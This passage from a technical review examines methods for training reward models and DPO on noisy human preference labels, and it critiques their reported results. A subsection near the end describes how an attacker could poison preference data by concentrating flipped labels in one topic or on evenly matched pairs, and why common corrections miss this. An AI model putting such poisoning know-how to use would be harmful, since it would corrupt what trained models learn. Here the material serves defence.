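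The methods also produce margins of different sizes. For a perfectly clear pair at a flip rate of 20%, the best-fitting margin is 0.75 with label smoothing, 1.39 with plain DPO, and unbounded with rDPO. The win rates follow the same order at every flip rate, although none of these three methods identifies individual errors. Down-weighting contradicted labels also enlarges the margins, as Luo and colleagues point out, because it removes the pairs that push against the model's current direction. Both newer methods may therefore achieve higher win rates partly because they move the model further from its starting point.

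Two other results fit this explanation. After one pass through clean data, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO reached 48.8% and 48.5%, close to what plain DPO reached after two. Label smoothing had the highest ranking accuracy but the worst win rate, and the newer methods had the lowest accuracy, so win rate did not simply reflect how well a model had learned the clean preferences. However, rescaling the margins alone gave a win rate of only 51.2% in PLC-DPO's ablations, so larger margins are unlikely to be the full explanation. A direct test would apply the same corrections to randomly chosen pairs, and if the win rate stayed the same, detecting suspect labels would have contributed nothing.

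Whether win rates stay flat as more labels are flipped also depends on how long training lasts. After a single pass over the data, RW-DPO's win rate was 48.8% with no labels flipped but 31.6% with 30% flipped, and PLC-DPO's dropped almost as much. The corrections don't help much until the model is reasonably well trained, and a single pass isn't enough training when many labels are flipped.

### Comparing labels with those of similar responses

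*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes SelectiveRM, which uses evidence that a single margin leaves out by comparing each label with the model's predictions for similar responses. SelectiveRM trains on ratings of single responses, so its results apply only loosely to preference pairs.

Like APLOT, SelectiveRM uses optimal transport, here to match recorded labels to predictions. It penalizes matching response i's label to the prediction for response j by the distance between the two texts' embeddings plus the mismatch between the label and the prediction. If an annotator rates a correct answer about Canberra as unhelpful, but the model predicts high ratings for several similar answers, matching that label to any of those predictions carries a high penalty. SelectiveRM matches only a fixed share of the data, so it can leave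 such a label out of that training step.

Pan and colleagues flipped training labels in three datasets and measured the error on unaltered test labels. On HelpSteer, mean squared error was 0.083 with ordinary training, 0.063 with the method, and 0.066 with the best alternative. On a safety dataset, the corresponding errors were 0.089, 0.057, and 0.062. Most of the gain came from leaving some labels unmatched. On HelpSteer, leaving some labels unmatched without using the embeddings gave an error of 0.065, and using the embeddings while matching every label gave 0.067.

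The best share to match was roughly one minus the flip rate, so the trainer again needs an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Pan and colleagues report estimates from a standard error-finding tool: 4% for HelpSteer, 6% for UltraFeedback and 39% for Anthropic's dialogues. The last figure shouldn't be read as a flip rate, because a tool that examines responses separately could flag many good responses that were correctly rejected in favor of better ones.

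### Weighting individual tokens

With PORT, Zhu and colleagues instead assign weights within a response. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A wrong answer about Australia's capital may contain only one wrong token among many harmless ones, but a pair-level correction treats them all the same.

At each position, PORT takes the probabilities that the model gives to the chosen and the rejected response's tokens, and converts them to ranks between 0 and 1 within the batch. The position's weight is

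1.5 · e^(−0.3 × (rejected rank − chosen rank))

Zhu and colleagues give less weight to a token position when the rejected token is much more probable than the chosen one, which they treat as a sign of noise. But the comparison pairs tokens by position alone, so the seventh token of one response may have nothing to do with the seventh token of the other.

On Anthropic's harmlessness data, PORT did best at every flip rate. With 20%, 30% and 40% of the training labels flipped, a separate model judged 56%, 55% and 53% of the PORT-trained model's answers safe, compared with 54%, 51% and 47% for β-DPO and 45%, 42% and 38% for plain DPO.

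These results don't show that PORT finds corrupted tokens. The rank difference always lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 1.1 and 2.0. PORT therefore amplifies every token relative to plain DPO, and a typical weight of 1.5 acts inside the loss much like a 50% increase in β. A fair test of the token weights would compare PORT to DPO with a constant token weight of 1.5.

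## Telling close calls and real disagreement from errors

Most of these corrections treat a contradicted label as a probable mistake, and PLC-DPO adds a tie state for pairs with small margins. Neither category fits a pair that annotators disagree about. If half the annotators strongly prefer a frank response to a user's first poem and half strongly prefer a warm one, the best single margin is 0, so the pair looks like a tie even though every annotator has a strong preference.

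A reward model rarely fits any one pair closely, because it learns from the whole dataset. If 75% of labels on similar pairs favour the warm response, the model will wrongly favour it in this pair too, by a margin of about 1.1. Every label for the frank response then looks like a possible error.

### What annotators disagree about

To find out how common such pairs are, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual annotations behind two datasets that had previously offered only combined labels. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs and could call one response slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

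They call a pair "diverging" if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was significant. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs are diverging. Many of these pairs are not close calls. In the test sets, 15% of MultiPref pairs and 12% of HelpSteer2 pairs had annotators on both sides who found their choice significantly better.

The researchers read samples of diverging pairs and identified ten causes. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one disagreement can have several causes.

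| Cause | What divides annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Which reasonable reading to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which poem or story is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies declining | 16% | 0% |
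| Capabilities | Whether to say the task is impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether a response contains a mistake, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual tastes and different readings of the prompt influence over 75% of disagreements, and that training methods wrongly treat disagreement as noise. The conclusion is plausible, but the taxonomy can't be used to count flipped labels, because its last row covers mistakes in the responses, such as a false claim about an algorithm, rather than mistakes in the labels. One annotator may have missed the false claim while another saw it and marked the response down.

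No row in the table covers annotators pressing the wrong key, and the method was unlikely to reveal such slips. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text of the pairs, and two responses nearly always differ in length or layout, so a slip on such a pair would look like a disagreement about verbosity. Counting the same differences in pairs that annotators agreed on would show how much of the disagreement those differences explain. When three of the researchers labelled 50 further pairs from each dataset, their agreement on the causes was also only moderate, with a Cohen's κ of just under 0.6.

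### Reward models are as decisive on disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama-3-8B, using either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's label. On held-out pairs, they measured the probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher. This probability depends only on the size of the margin, not on which response the annotators chose. The table shows the averages for MultiPref.

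| Held-out pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Most annotators declared a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Diverging preferences | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 |

Margins are clearly smaller on pairs that most people saw as a tie, so they do carry information about close calls. But they are as large on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, and training on every label shrinks all the margins without changing this pattern. Disputed pairs probably get large margins because their two answers often differ in obvious ways, such as length, and the model applies the dataset's average preference to those differences.

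A small margin is therefore not useful for detecting disagreement. When the researchers used it to identify pairs with significantly diverging preferences, the AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.49 across both datasets, slightly worse than guessing.

AI judges behave similarly. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 74% of pairs where annotators' preferences diverged and 73% of pairs where they agreed. Where annotators disagreed about whether to comply with a request or refuse it, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. If such a judge labelled a dataset, most of these disputes would appear as ordinary wins for the complying response, so a filter would have little inconsistency to detect.

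### Giving each response a spread as well as a score

A distributional reward model predicts how much opinions of a response vary, as well as its average reward. In the version that Zhang and colleagues propose, annotators' rewards for a response follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The difference between responses A and B then has

mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

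During training, ρ is the share of annotators who declared a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant. This accounts for people's tendency to like or dislike both responses when they see them as similar. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 means a tie, a larger difference, up to 1.5 in either direction, means "slightly better", and anything beyond that means "significantly better". Training matches the predicted share of each label to the observed share.

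This separates the email summaries from the poem responses, although the average difference is 0 for both:

| Predicted label | Summaries, standard deviation 0.3 | Poem responses, standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | 90% | 20% |
| Slightly better, either way | 10% | 35% |
| Significantly better, either way | Under 0.1% | 45% |

The ordinal loss described earlier also divides margins into intervals, but it has no separate spread for each response.

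On MultiPref, the new model identified disputed pairs with an AUROC of 0.615, compared with 0.458 for a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels. On HelpSteer2, a variant that predicts the full distribution of 1-to-5 ratings reached 0.648, compared with 0.482. Accuracy at predicting the preferred response barely changed on MultiPref and fell from 68.3% to 65.9% with the HelpSteer2 variant. An AUROC near 0.65 is good enough to help choose which pairs to send to more annotators, but too low to determine whether a particular pair is disputed. The test contained no known labeling errors, so it doesn't show that a predicted spread can separate disputes from errors.

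The ties and strength levels matter here. An earlier distributional model that learned only from winners had AUROCs of 0.549 and 0.573 and accuracies of just 53.3% and 57.4%. A basic difficulty with such training, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, is that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. On a single pair, a gap of 1 with a spread of 1 and a gap of 4 with a spread of 4 both predict that 84% of people will prefer the same response.

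Their remedy is to also ask whether each response clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. If 84% of people say a response clears the low bar and 16% say it clears the high one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If those shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 4.

Fang and colleagues prove that two bars are enough, and report better reward models on four datasets with split votes. But they generated the extra labels by applying cutoffs to one overall score per response, taken from a reward model or combined ratings. A single score doesn't show how much people differ, so the fitted spread may partly measure how hard that score is to predict.

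### When the difference is hard to see

People can also split evenly when one response is much better and they share the same tastes. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models annotators with limited time, who notice some differences more easily than others. The log-odds that they prefer response A to response B are

η + βΔ*

Here Δ* is how much better A is on full consideration, β is how strongly that difference affects the choice, and η is the effect of anything unrelated to that difference, such as presentation order or format. The model draws on the economics of rational inattention, in which people gather evidence only while it is worth the effort. The harder the evidence is to gather, the smaller β becomes.

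Suppose one email summary is slightly better than another (Δ* = 0.4, β = 1). In a second pair, a correct program is far better than a copy with one fatal bug (Δ* = 8), but the bug is hard to spot (β = 0.05). If η is 0, both pairs have log-odds of 0.4, so 60% of annotators choose the better response. Xing calls the summaries "hard because close" and the programs "hard because hidden". A Bradley–Terry model would give both pairs a margin of 0.4.

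If an annotator misses a bug and picks the faulty program, the label is wrong, and someone who ran the code would reverse it. But it isn't a flipped label, because it records what the annotator thought.

Uneven attention can even make a reward model reverse a correct majority preference. In Xing's example, the true rewards of responses A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. At one setting, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. Each majority prefers the better response, but the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A a reward of about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C 0. B scores highest because its advantage over C is easy to see. A pair correctly labeled A over B therefore has a slightly negative margin.

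No set of single scores can fit these percentages exactly. The log-odds of A over B (0.4) and of B over C (2.0) should add up to the log-odds of A over C, but those are 0.4, not 2.4. Xing looked for such inconsistent loops in 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models on Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena). Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. In votes simulated from a single-score model, they accounted for 2.5% on average, and reached 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

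This is decent evidence that one score per model doesn't fit the votes perfectly, though the misfit is small. It is weak evidence about attention. The votes combine many prompts and people, and Xing notes that this mixing can produce loops by itself. The excess was largest on coding prompts, as the theory predicts, but it wasn't statistically significant there, and it was absent on maths prompts, where mistakes can be just as hard to spot. Counting ties as half a win for each side also weakened the overall result (p = 0.06).

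More labels of the same kind can't separate Δ*, η and β. If η and β are unknown, they can be chosen to make any Δ* fit the observed percentages, even one with the opposite sign. When η is large enough in favour of a polished but false proof, extra labels only make it more certain that the majority will prefer that proof.

Even with no such pull and a known β, weak attention greatly increases the number of labels needed. Suppose the true difference is 1 in one direction or the other, and the trainer wants to identify the better response with at most a 5% chance of error. Xing's bound requires at least 4 labels when β is 1 and at least 324 when β is 0.1. Giving annotators more time or a way to run the code could help more than hiring hundreds of them.

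Xing also suggests recording response times. In an existing experiment, 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, and their average time fell from 2.2 seconds on ties to 1.4 seconds on the largest differences. Response times therefore gave some information about the size of the difference, which single choices gave almost none of. But the differences between the bars were visible. An annotator who misses a bug may answer quickly, so a fast choice doesn't rule out a hidden difference.

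### Labels that may express no preference

Some annotators may have no preference to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers should check for this before deciding how to combine labels. They draw on a 1964 study of public opinion, which found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question at different times. Political scientists call these answers "non-attitudes". Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from genuine preferences, preferences that people construct on the spot, and misuse of the rating task.

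In PRISM, a dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale, researchers found 44 cases where the same annotator rated an identical prompt and response at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as problems with the task and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

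These shares don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the sample contains only inconsistent ratings. The classification also depended on whether the researchers thought anyone could care about the content, and they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. A careless click would produce the same scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks, which makes it less likely that carelessness explains all of it.

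They then tested whether inconsistency affects combined labels, using PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Filtering out the more inconsistent annotators changed the majority label (harmful or not harmful) for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average.

The result shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the filter removed errors. The filter measures inconsistency as the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, relative to the variance of random selections of that person's ratings. Someone who rates a question about self-harm prevention 10 and a request for instructions 95 will tend to look less consistent than someone who rates every self-harm prompt 90, even though the first person may be judging more carefully. The 13-point difference could also reflect two groups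 with different views of harm.

An appendix describes the test with random panels of five. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, 17 prompts changed classification when only the consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the *inconsistent* half did. Comparing random halves of the annotators would show how many changes to expect without filtering for consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether this kind of filtering improves reward models.

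### The case for treating some disagreement as error

Some ratings are hard to defend as preferences. In PRISM, two chatbot responses only repeated the user's message, and annotators gave them 47 and 91 on one occasion but 1 and 50 on another. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines an annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, and says better training, guidelines and interfaces can often reduce such errors. It attributes fewer than 25% of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to pure error. That figure seems to come from the taxonomy of Zhang and colleagues, where the error row counts flawed responses, so it isn't a reliable upper limit on the share of wrong labels.

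Multiplying the row's percentages by the share of diverging pairs suggests that disputes over flawed responses affect 5 to 6% of all pairs in each dataset. Annotators could have missed the flaw in many of these pairs, and better checking would correct those labels.

A contradiction between one person's answers is stronger evidence of a mistake than a disagreement between two people. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats a pair as an error if the chosen response has a lower quality label than the rejected one, for example if the chosen response is labeled "normal" and the rejected one "good". This check needs no reward model. It would catch someone who rated the Canberra answer higher and then pressed the key for Sydney, but not someone who mixed up the two columns throughout, because the ratings and the choice would both be reversed.

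Keeping every sincere label can also make a reward model worse. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial cues such as text format. AI judges labelled pairs better when the researchers specified in advance what the preference should depend on, which also helped the researchers avoid conflicting pairs. If a developer specifies that shorter answers should win, a label favouring the longer answer is an error, even if the annotator sincerely prefers that answer. The number of errors in a dataset therefore depends partly on what the developer wants the labels to measure.

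### Which pairs a margin can tell apart

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that an even split in anonymous forced choices is compatible with three very different situations. Asking the same people again identifies a lasting split, and letting people decline to choose identifies an absence of preference, so it takes both to distinguish all three:

| Reason for the even split | Two people disagree | One person's two answers differ | People decline to choose, if allowed |
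|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choice varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half the people always prefer each response | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The proof assumes that people don't remember their first answer, and the researchers tested it only on simulated data. The table has no separate category for mistakes. An accidental slip would add to the random variation, while someone who misunderstood the instructions would repeat the mistake and appear to have a lasting preference.

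A margin can help a trainer decide which pairs to ask these questions about, but it can't replace either question. Its size separates clear, agreed wins from close calls reasonably well on average, though a margin near zero may also come from an even split among annotators, a hidden difference or a lack of preference. A strongly negative held-out margin is unlikely to come from a close call, but it could come from a labeling slip, a sincere minority view or a mistake by the model.

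Asking the same annotator again is a good way to follow up on a pair with a strongly negative margin. The annotator will probably correct a slip but repeat a sincere view, though a repeated answer could also come from a misunderstanding. When the margin is near zero, letting annotators express no preference can identify some of the pairs that nobody cares about. If the pair contains two programs, running them is more useful than asking again or offering a no-preference option, because an annotator who missed the bug once will probably miss it again.

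## When the errors follow a pattern the model shares or an attacker chose

If one annotator misses the bug in a polished program, others will probably miss it too, and a reward model trained on their labels will learn to score such programs higher. It will then give the wrong labels positive margins. A negative margin in such a dataset may mean only that the label goes against a pattern the model learned from the other labels.

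### A bias that annotators and the model share

Suppose a dataset contains 100 pairs in which one response is much longer than the other. In 60 of them the longer response is better, and annotators always choose it. In the other 40 the longer response is worse because it is full of padding, but hurried annotators choose it in 30 of them. The labels therefore favour the longer response in 90 pairs, and a reward model that relies on length learns to give the longer response a margin of log 9, or about 2.2.

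| Pairs | Better response | Label | Reward margin | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Longer | Longer (correct) | +2.2 | No |
| 30 | Shorter | Longer (wrong) | +2.2 | No |
| 10 | Shorter | Shorter (correct) | −2.2 | Yes |

If a trainer flags pairs with negative margins, all ten flagged labels are correct, and none of the 30 wrong labels are flagged. Dropping the flagged pairs raises the share of wrong labels from 30% to 33%, and reversing their labels raises it to 40%.

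The usual precautions don't help here. Held-out margins protect against memorised labels, but the model would still learn the length bias from the rest of the data, where it is just as common. Averaging ten models removes chance differences between training runs, but all ten would learn the same rule. More labels from the same annotators would only reinforce it. A longer warm-up, which left PLC-DPO's detection of random flips unchanged, would give the model more time to learn the rule before the corrections begin.

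Corrections during training can strengthen the bias. Ordinary training balances at a margin of 2.2, where the ten correct labels for shorter responses have a gradient weight of 0.90 each and the 90 labels for longer ones have a weight of 0.10 each. If a method halves the influence of contradicted labels, the balance moves to log 18, or 2.9. The model then contradicts the ten labels more strongly, and a method that bases a label's weight on how strongly the model contradicts it will reduce their influence again.

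A more capable model doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. If it could detect padding, it would treat the 40 padded pairs as a separate group, but three quarters of the labels in that group are wrong, so it would still favour padding by log 3, or about 1.1. If annotators had wrongly preferred the padded response in only 10 of the 40 pairs, the same model would rank all 40 correctly and flag exactly the 10 wrong labels. Margins can therefore find errors that follow a pattern, as long as most labels are right among the pairs that the model treats as alike, which a low flip rate across the whole dataset doesn't guarantee.

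### Planted length bias: Dr.DPO and GAPO

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, introduced a bias of this kind into Anthropic's dialogue data by flipping labels so that the altered ones favoured shorter responses. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with each of three methods. The table shows how often each model ranked test pairs correctly.

| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | Dr.DPO, random flips | GAPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr.DPO, flips by length | GAPO, flips by length |
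|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

Dr.DPO, a 2024 method based on distributionally robust optimisation, in effect gives a pair less weight when its label fits the model badly. It beats plain DPO at every rate of random flips, but when flips depend on length, it falls below plain DPO from 20% onwards and does worse than guessing. The feedback in the 100-pair example would produce this result, because once the model has learned that shorter is better, correct labels that favour longer responses fit badly and lose weight. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, since the experiment didn't track Dr.DPO's weights.

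GAPO, the method that Cho and colleagues propose, tests how stable a margin is instead of looking at its sign. For each batch of pairs, it works as follows:

1. Compute each pair's margin from the average log-probability per token, as SimPO does.
2. Find the small change to the model's parameters that would lower the batch's average margin fastest, and apply it temporarily.
3. Measure how far each pair's own margin drops, then undo the change.
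4. Train on each pair with a weight proportional to σ(γ − β × drop), where β and γ are fixed settings.

With β at 2 and γ at 0.5, a pair gets a weight of 0.62 if its margin doesn't change, 0.38 if the margin drops by 0.5, and 0.82 if it rises by 0.5.

This rule would help in the 100-pair example. A change that weakens the model's preference for length lowers the margins of the 90 labels for longer responses and raises those of the ten correct labels for shorter ones, so the ten gain weight. But when the researchers flipped 20% of labels at random, the flipped pairs ended the first pass through the data with weights 16.9% lower than the others. By the same logic, they should have gained weight, because they also go against the majority.

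The size of a pair's gradient may matter more than how well that gradient agrees with the rest of the batch. In a batch of 64 orthogonal gradients of equal length, each would have an alignment of 0.125 with the average because it is part of that average. Cho and colleagues measured a median of 0.084 in batches of 64 pairs. Ranking pairs by gradient size alone gave nearly the same order as GAPO's probe, with a correlation of 0.91. Yet weighting by gradient size gained only 1.4 points over SimPO on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 3.6 for GAPO. Both gains come from single runs, and SimPO's score had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across three other training seeds.

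GAPO is only partly robust to length-biased labels. Flipping 20% of labels by length lowers its accuracy by 8.5 points, compared with 1.9 for random flips, and at 40% it only matches plain DPO. Part of its advantage may come from averaging log-probabilities, which limits the effect of length, whereas DPO sums them over the whole response. Testing SimPO on the same flips would have shown how much the stability probe adds.

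GAPO isn't a good detector either. When 20% of pairs were flipped at random, 30.1% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth were flipped. Flagging that fifth would therefore catch about 30% of the flips, compared with 20% by chance. Cho and colleagues warn against using the weights to classify labels. They also write that systematically biased pairs tend to get lower weights, but they report weight statistics only for random flips.

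### Letting the chance of a flip depend on the pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, model the errors directly. Their method, FA-DPO, gives each pair its own chance ε of a flip and uses the loss

−log[(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)]

RW-DPO uses the same loss, with its reliability weight w in place of 1 − ε. But RW-DPO adjusts w separately for each pair, while FA-DPO uses logistic regression to predict ε from features of the pair. These features are the average of, and difference between, the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards. Pairs with similar features get a similar ε, so FA-DPO can learn that one kind of pair has unreliable labels. When ε passes 0.5, the gradient reverses. For example, a pair with an ε of 0.8 and a margin of 0 gets a weight of −0.30, so the model learns the opposite of the label.

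Xu and colleagues prove that this loss is consistent: with enough data, training on the flipped labels leads to the same model as ordinary training on clean ones. The proof requires the true ε for every pair, and no ε may be exactly 0.5, since that pair's label would carry no information. A second theorem, on learning ε from the data, guarantees fast convergence if the language model already predicts clean preferences correctly. But getting such a model through the first theorem requires already knowing ε. The second proof also excludes evenly matched pairs, because their labels give no information about the flip rate.

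After a warm-up, the method alternates between updating the flip model and the language model. The warm-up relies on the language model learning the general pattern before it memorises errors. The shared length bias breaks that assumption because the general pattern is itself wrong.

FA-DPO's features also can't describe the bias in the 100-pair example, because they measure how much the two lengths differ but not which response is longer. The flip model can learn that labels are less reliable when lengths differ a lot, but not that annotators favour the longer response. If all 100 pairs have similar features, the natural fit to a 90–10 split is an error rate of at most 10%, with the ten correct labels treated as the likely errors. Giving the method the true average error rate of 30% would make things worse, because the formula then allows at most 70% of labels to favour one side, and a 90%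 majority pushes the margin for longer responses up without limit.

In their experiments, Xu and colleagues tested a different kind of pattern. They scored each pair with a randomly initialised flip model and flipped every pair that scored above a threshold. They chose the flip model's parameters so that the desired share of the data would be flipped. The table shows the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on unaltered test pairs.

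| Method | UltraFeedback, 0% | 20% | 40% | HH-Golden, 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 | 98.9 | 83.5 | 58.6 |
| rDPO | 70.1 | 61.7 | 47.7 | 96.8 | 87.8 | 56.8 |
| ROPO | 70.8 | 58.9 | 54.1 | 98.8 | 82.9 | 62.0 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 98.8 |

Flips that ruin the other methods barely affect FA-DPO, even though the researchers gave its flip model only the length features. On Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it led the next-best method by 12 to 14 points of accuracy at a 40% flip rate. But the test suits the method, because the flips affect every pair in one region of the feature space and none outside it. The language model can therefore learn the true preferences outside the region and apply them inside it. Whether a label is flipped also depends on the pair, not on which response is longer, so the flips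 don't give the model a preference for length.

The method has a smaller advantage when the flipped region is small, and its accuracy depends on a good start. With 10% of UltraFeedback flipped, it scored 67.2%, only 1.3 points ahead of rDPO. Without the warm-up, accuracy on HH-Golden with 20% of labels flipped fell from 97–99% to 77–85%.

### Labels that someone flips on purpose

Random flips are spread across the dataset, so as long as the overall rate is well below one half, correct labels remain the majority in almost every group of similar pairs, and a model can still learn the right preference. An attacker may be able to flip only a few labels, but can concentrate them in one topic. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, a 1% flip rate is 1,000 labels, which could be a majority within a small topic. The model would then learn the false preference for that topic, and its margins would make the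 flipped labels look correct.

Corrections such as rDPO fail here because they rely on flips cancelling out on average, and deliberately chosen flips don't. Even without a deliberate pattern, a 10% increase in the flip rate can reduce a model's win rate by 30%, according to a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that Xu and colleagues cite. Xu and colleagues name malicious changes to labels as one source of noise, but their experiments don't include an attacker.

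Flipped labels are easiest to find on clear-cut pairs. If someone marks Sydney as the capital of Australia, all the other relevant data contradicts the label. When the two responses are close in quality, a flipped label looks like any other. This is one reason RW-DPO did much better in simulations that flipped only clear-cut pairs than on random flips with a real language model.

Accidental flips on evenly matched pairs do little damage because they leave the labels split 50–50. Deliberate flips can skew that split. If an attacker reverses 20% of the labels on these pairs, and the reversed labels all favour the same kind of response, the split becomes 70–30 and the model learns a margin of 0.85 instead of zero.

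A trainer can collect pairs that independent judges consider evenly matched and check whether the labels lean towards longer answers, a particular product or one side of a controversy. No single label in that group would look suspicious, but a lean across the group would. Such a lean doesn't prove tampering, since annotators may sincerely share a preference, but the trainer can use it to decide where to collect fresh labels.

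### Consistency under rephrased prompts

One way to avoid relying on the recorded labels is to ask whether the model's judgments hold up when the wording of a prompt changes. Qu and colleagues use this idea in PACMR-DPO, published in July 2026. A small network sets each pair's weight from the difference and the sum of the two implicit rewards. To train that network, the method repeats these steps:

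1. Make a trial update to the language model with the current weights.
2. On a second batch, treat the updated model's confident judgments as provisional labels. A judgment counts as confident if the model gives one response at least a 60% chance of being preferred.
3. Replace each prompt with a version translated into Chinese and back, leave the responses unchanged, and measure how well the model reproduces its judgments.
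4. Adjust the weight network to improve that score, then make the real update with the new weights.

Steps 2 and 3 don't use the recorded labels, so the network isn't directly rewarded for agreeing with them. With random flips, it learned to distinguish flipped pairs from the rest fairly well in some settings. On Reddit summaries with 20% of labels flipped, the average weight was 0.33 for flipped pairs and 0.72 for the others. On Anthropic's dialogues with 40% flipped, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.52.

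GPT-5.1 compared the trained models' outputs with those of plain DPO, counting ties separately. On the dialogues with 30% of labels flipped, PACMR-DPO won 74.0% of its comparisons and Dr.DPO won 60.6%. At 40%, PACMR-DPO won 40.6% and rDPO won 41.4%. A simpler version of PACMR-DPO with a fixed weight of σ(Δ) did about as well as the full method on the summaries at 30% flips, but at 40% it won 49.4% of its comparisons, compared with 61.1% for the full method.

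However, a model can be consistently wrong. Qu and colleagues tested the rephrasing step on a model trained on Anthropic's original labels, comparing its confident judgments before and after back-translation. The judgments stayed the same in 97.2% of cases but matched the original labels in only 75.6%. At least 88% of the judgments that contradicted the labels therefore survived the rephrasing, even if all the changes were among them. Some of those labels may be wrong, but the result shows that consistency is weak evidence of correctness.

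This test wouldn't detect a preference for longer responses, because the method rewords only the prompt and the longer response stays longer. In the 100-pair example, the model would repeat all 40 of its wrong judgments, and the weight network would get no signal to favour the ten correct labels. The experiments used only random flips, so they don't test this case. Padding the shorter response or trimming the longer one would expose the bias, but the trainer would first have to suspect length. Qu and colleagues leave the responses alone because rewriting them could change which one is better.

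They also compared the consistency check with a small set of trusted labels, which covered 256 summary pairs or 512 dialogue pairs. A label in this set was reversed if three language models all judged it wrong. PACMR-DPO, which uses the consistency check, won more often in four of six settings. But the label errors were random flips, which give the model no shared bias to learn. Trusted labels should help most when there is a shared bias, so this result doesn't show that they are unnecessary.

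### Weights tuned on a trusted target set

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, October 2026) describes "dataweighting", a method based on trusted labels. It starts with a weight of 1 for every training pair. After a stretch of training, it calculates how a small change in each weight would have changed the reward model's loss on a trusted target set. It then raises the weights of pairs that reduce this loss, lowers the weights of pairs that increase it, and repeats.

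A pair's weight depends on how training on it affects the model's performance on the target set, not on the pair's own margin. A pair whose label matches the model's ranking can therefore still lose weight if it hurts that performance. In the 100-pair example, this could expose the 30 wrong labels, provided the target set contains padded responses with correct labels.

In the main test, the researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen reward model on 155,577 votes from the chatbot comparison site Arena. The target set contained 6,796 pairs about science, maths and code, with labels from qualified annotators or checks against known answers. On separate pairs from the same sources, dataweighting reduced the loss from 0.663 to 0.557. Guessing would give 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned very little that applied to these pairs. In a smaller experiment, as few as 250 target pairs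 improved the weights, and setting some trusted pairs aside as the target set and training on the rest worked better than training on all of them.

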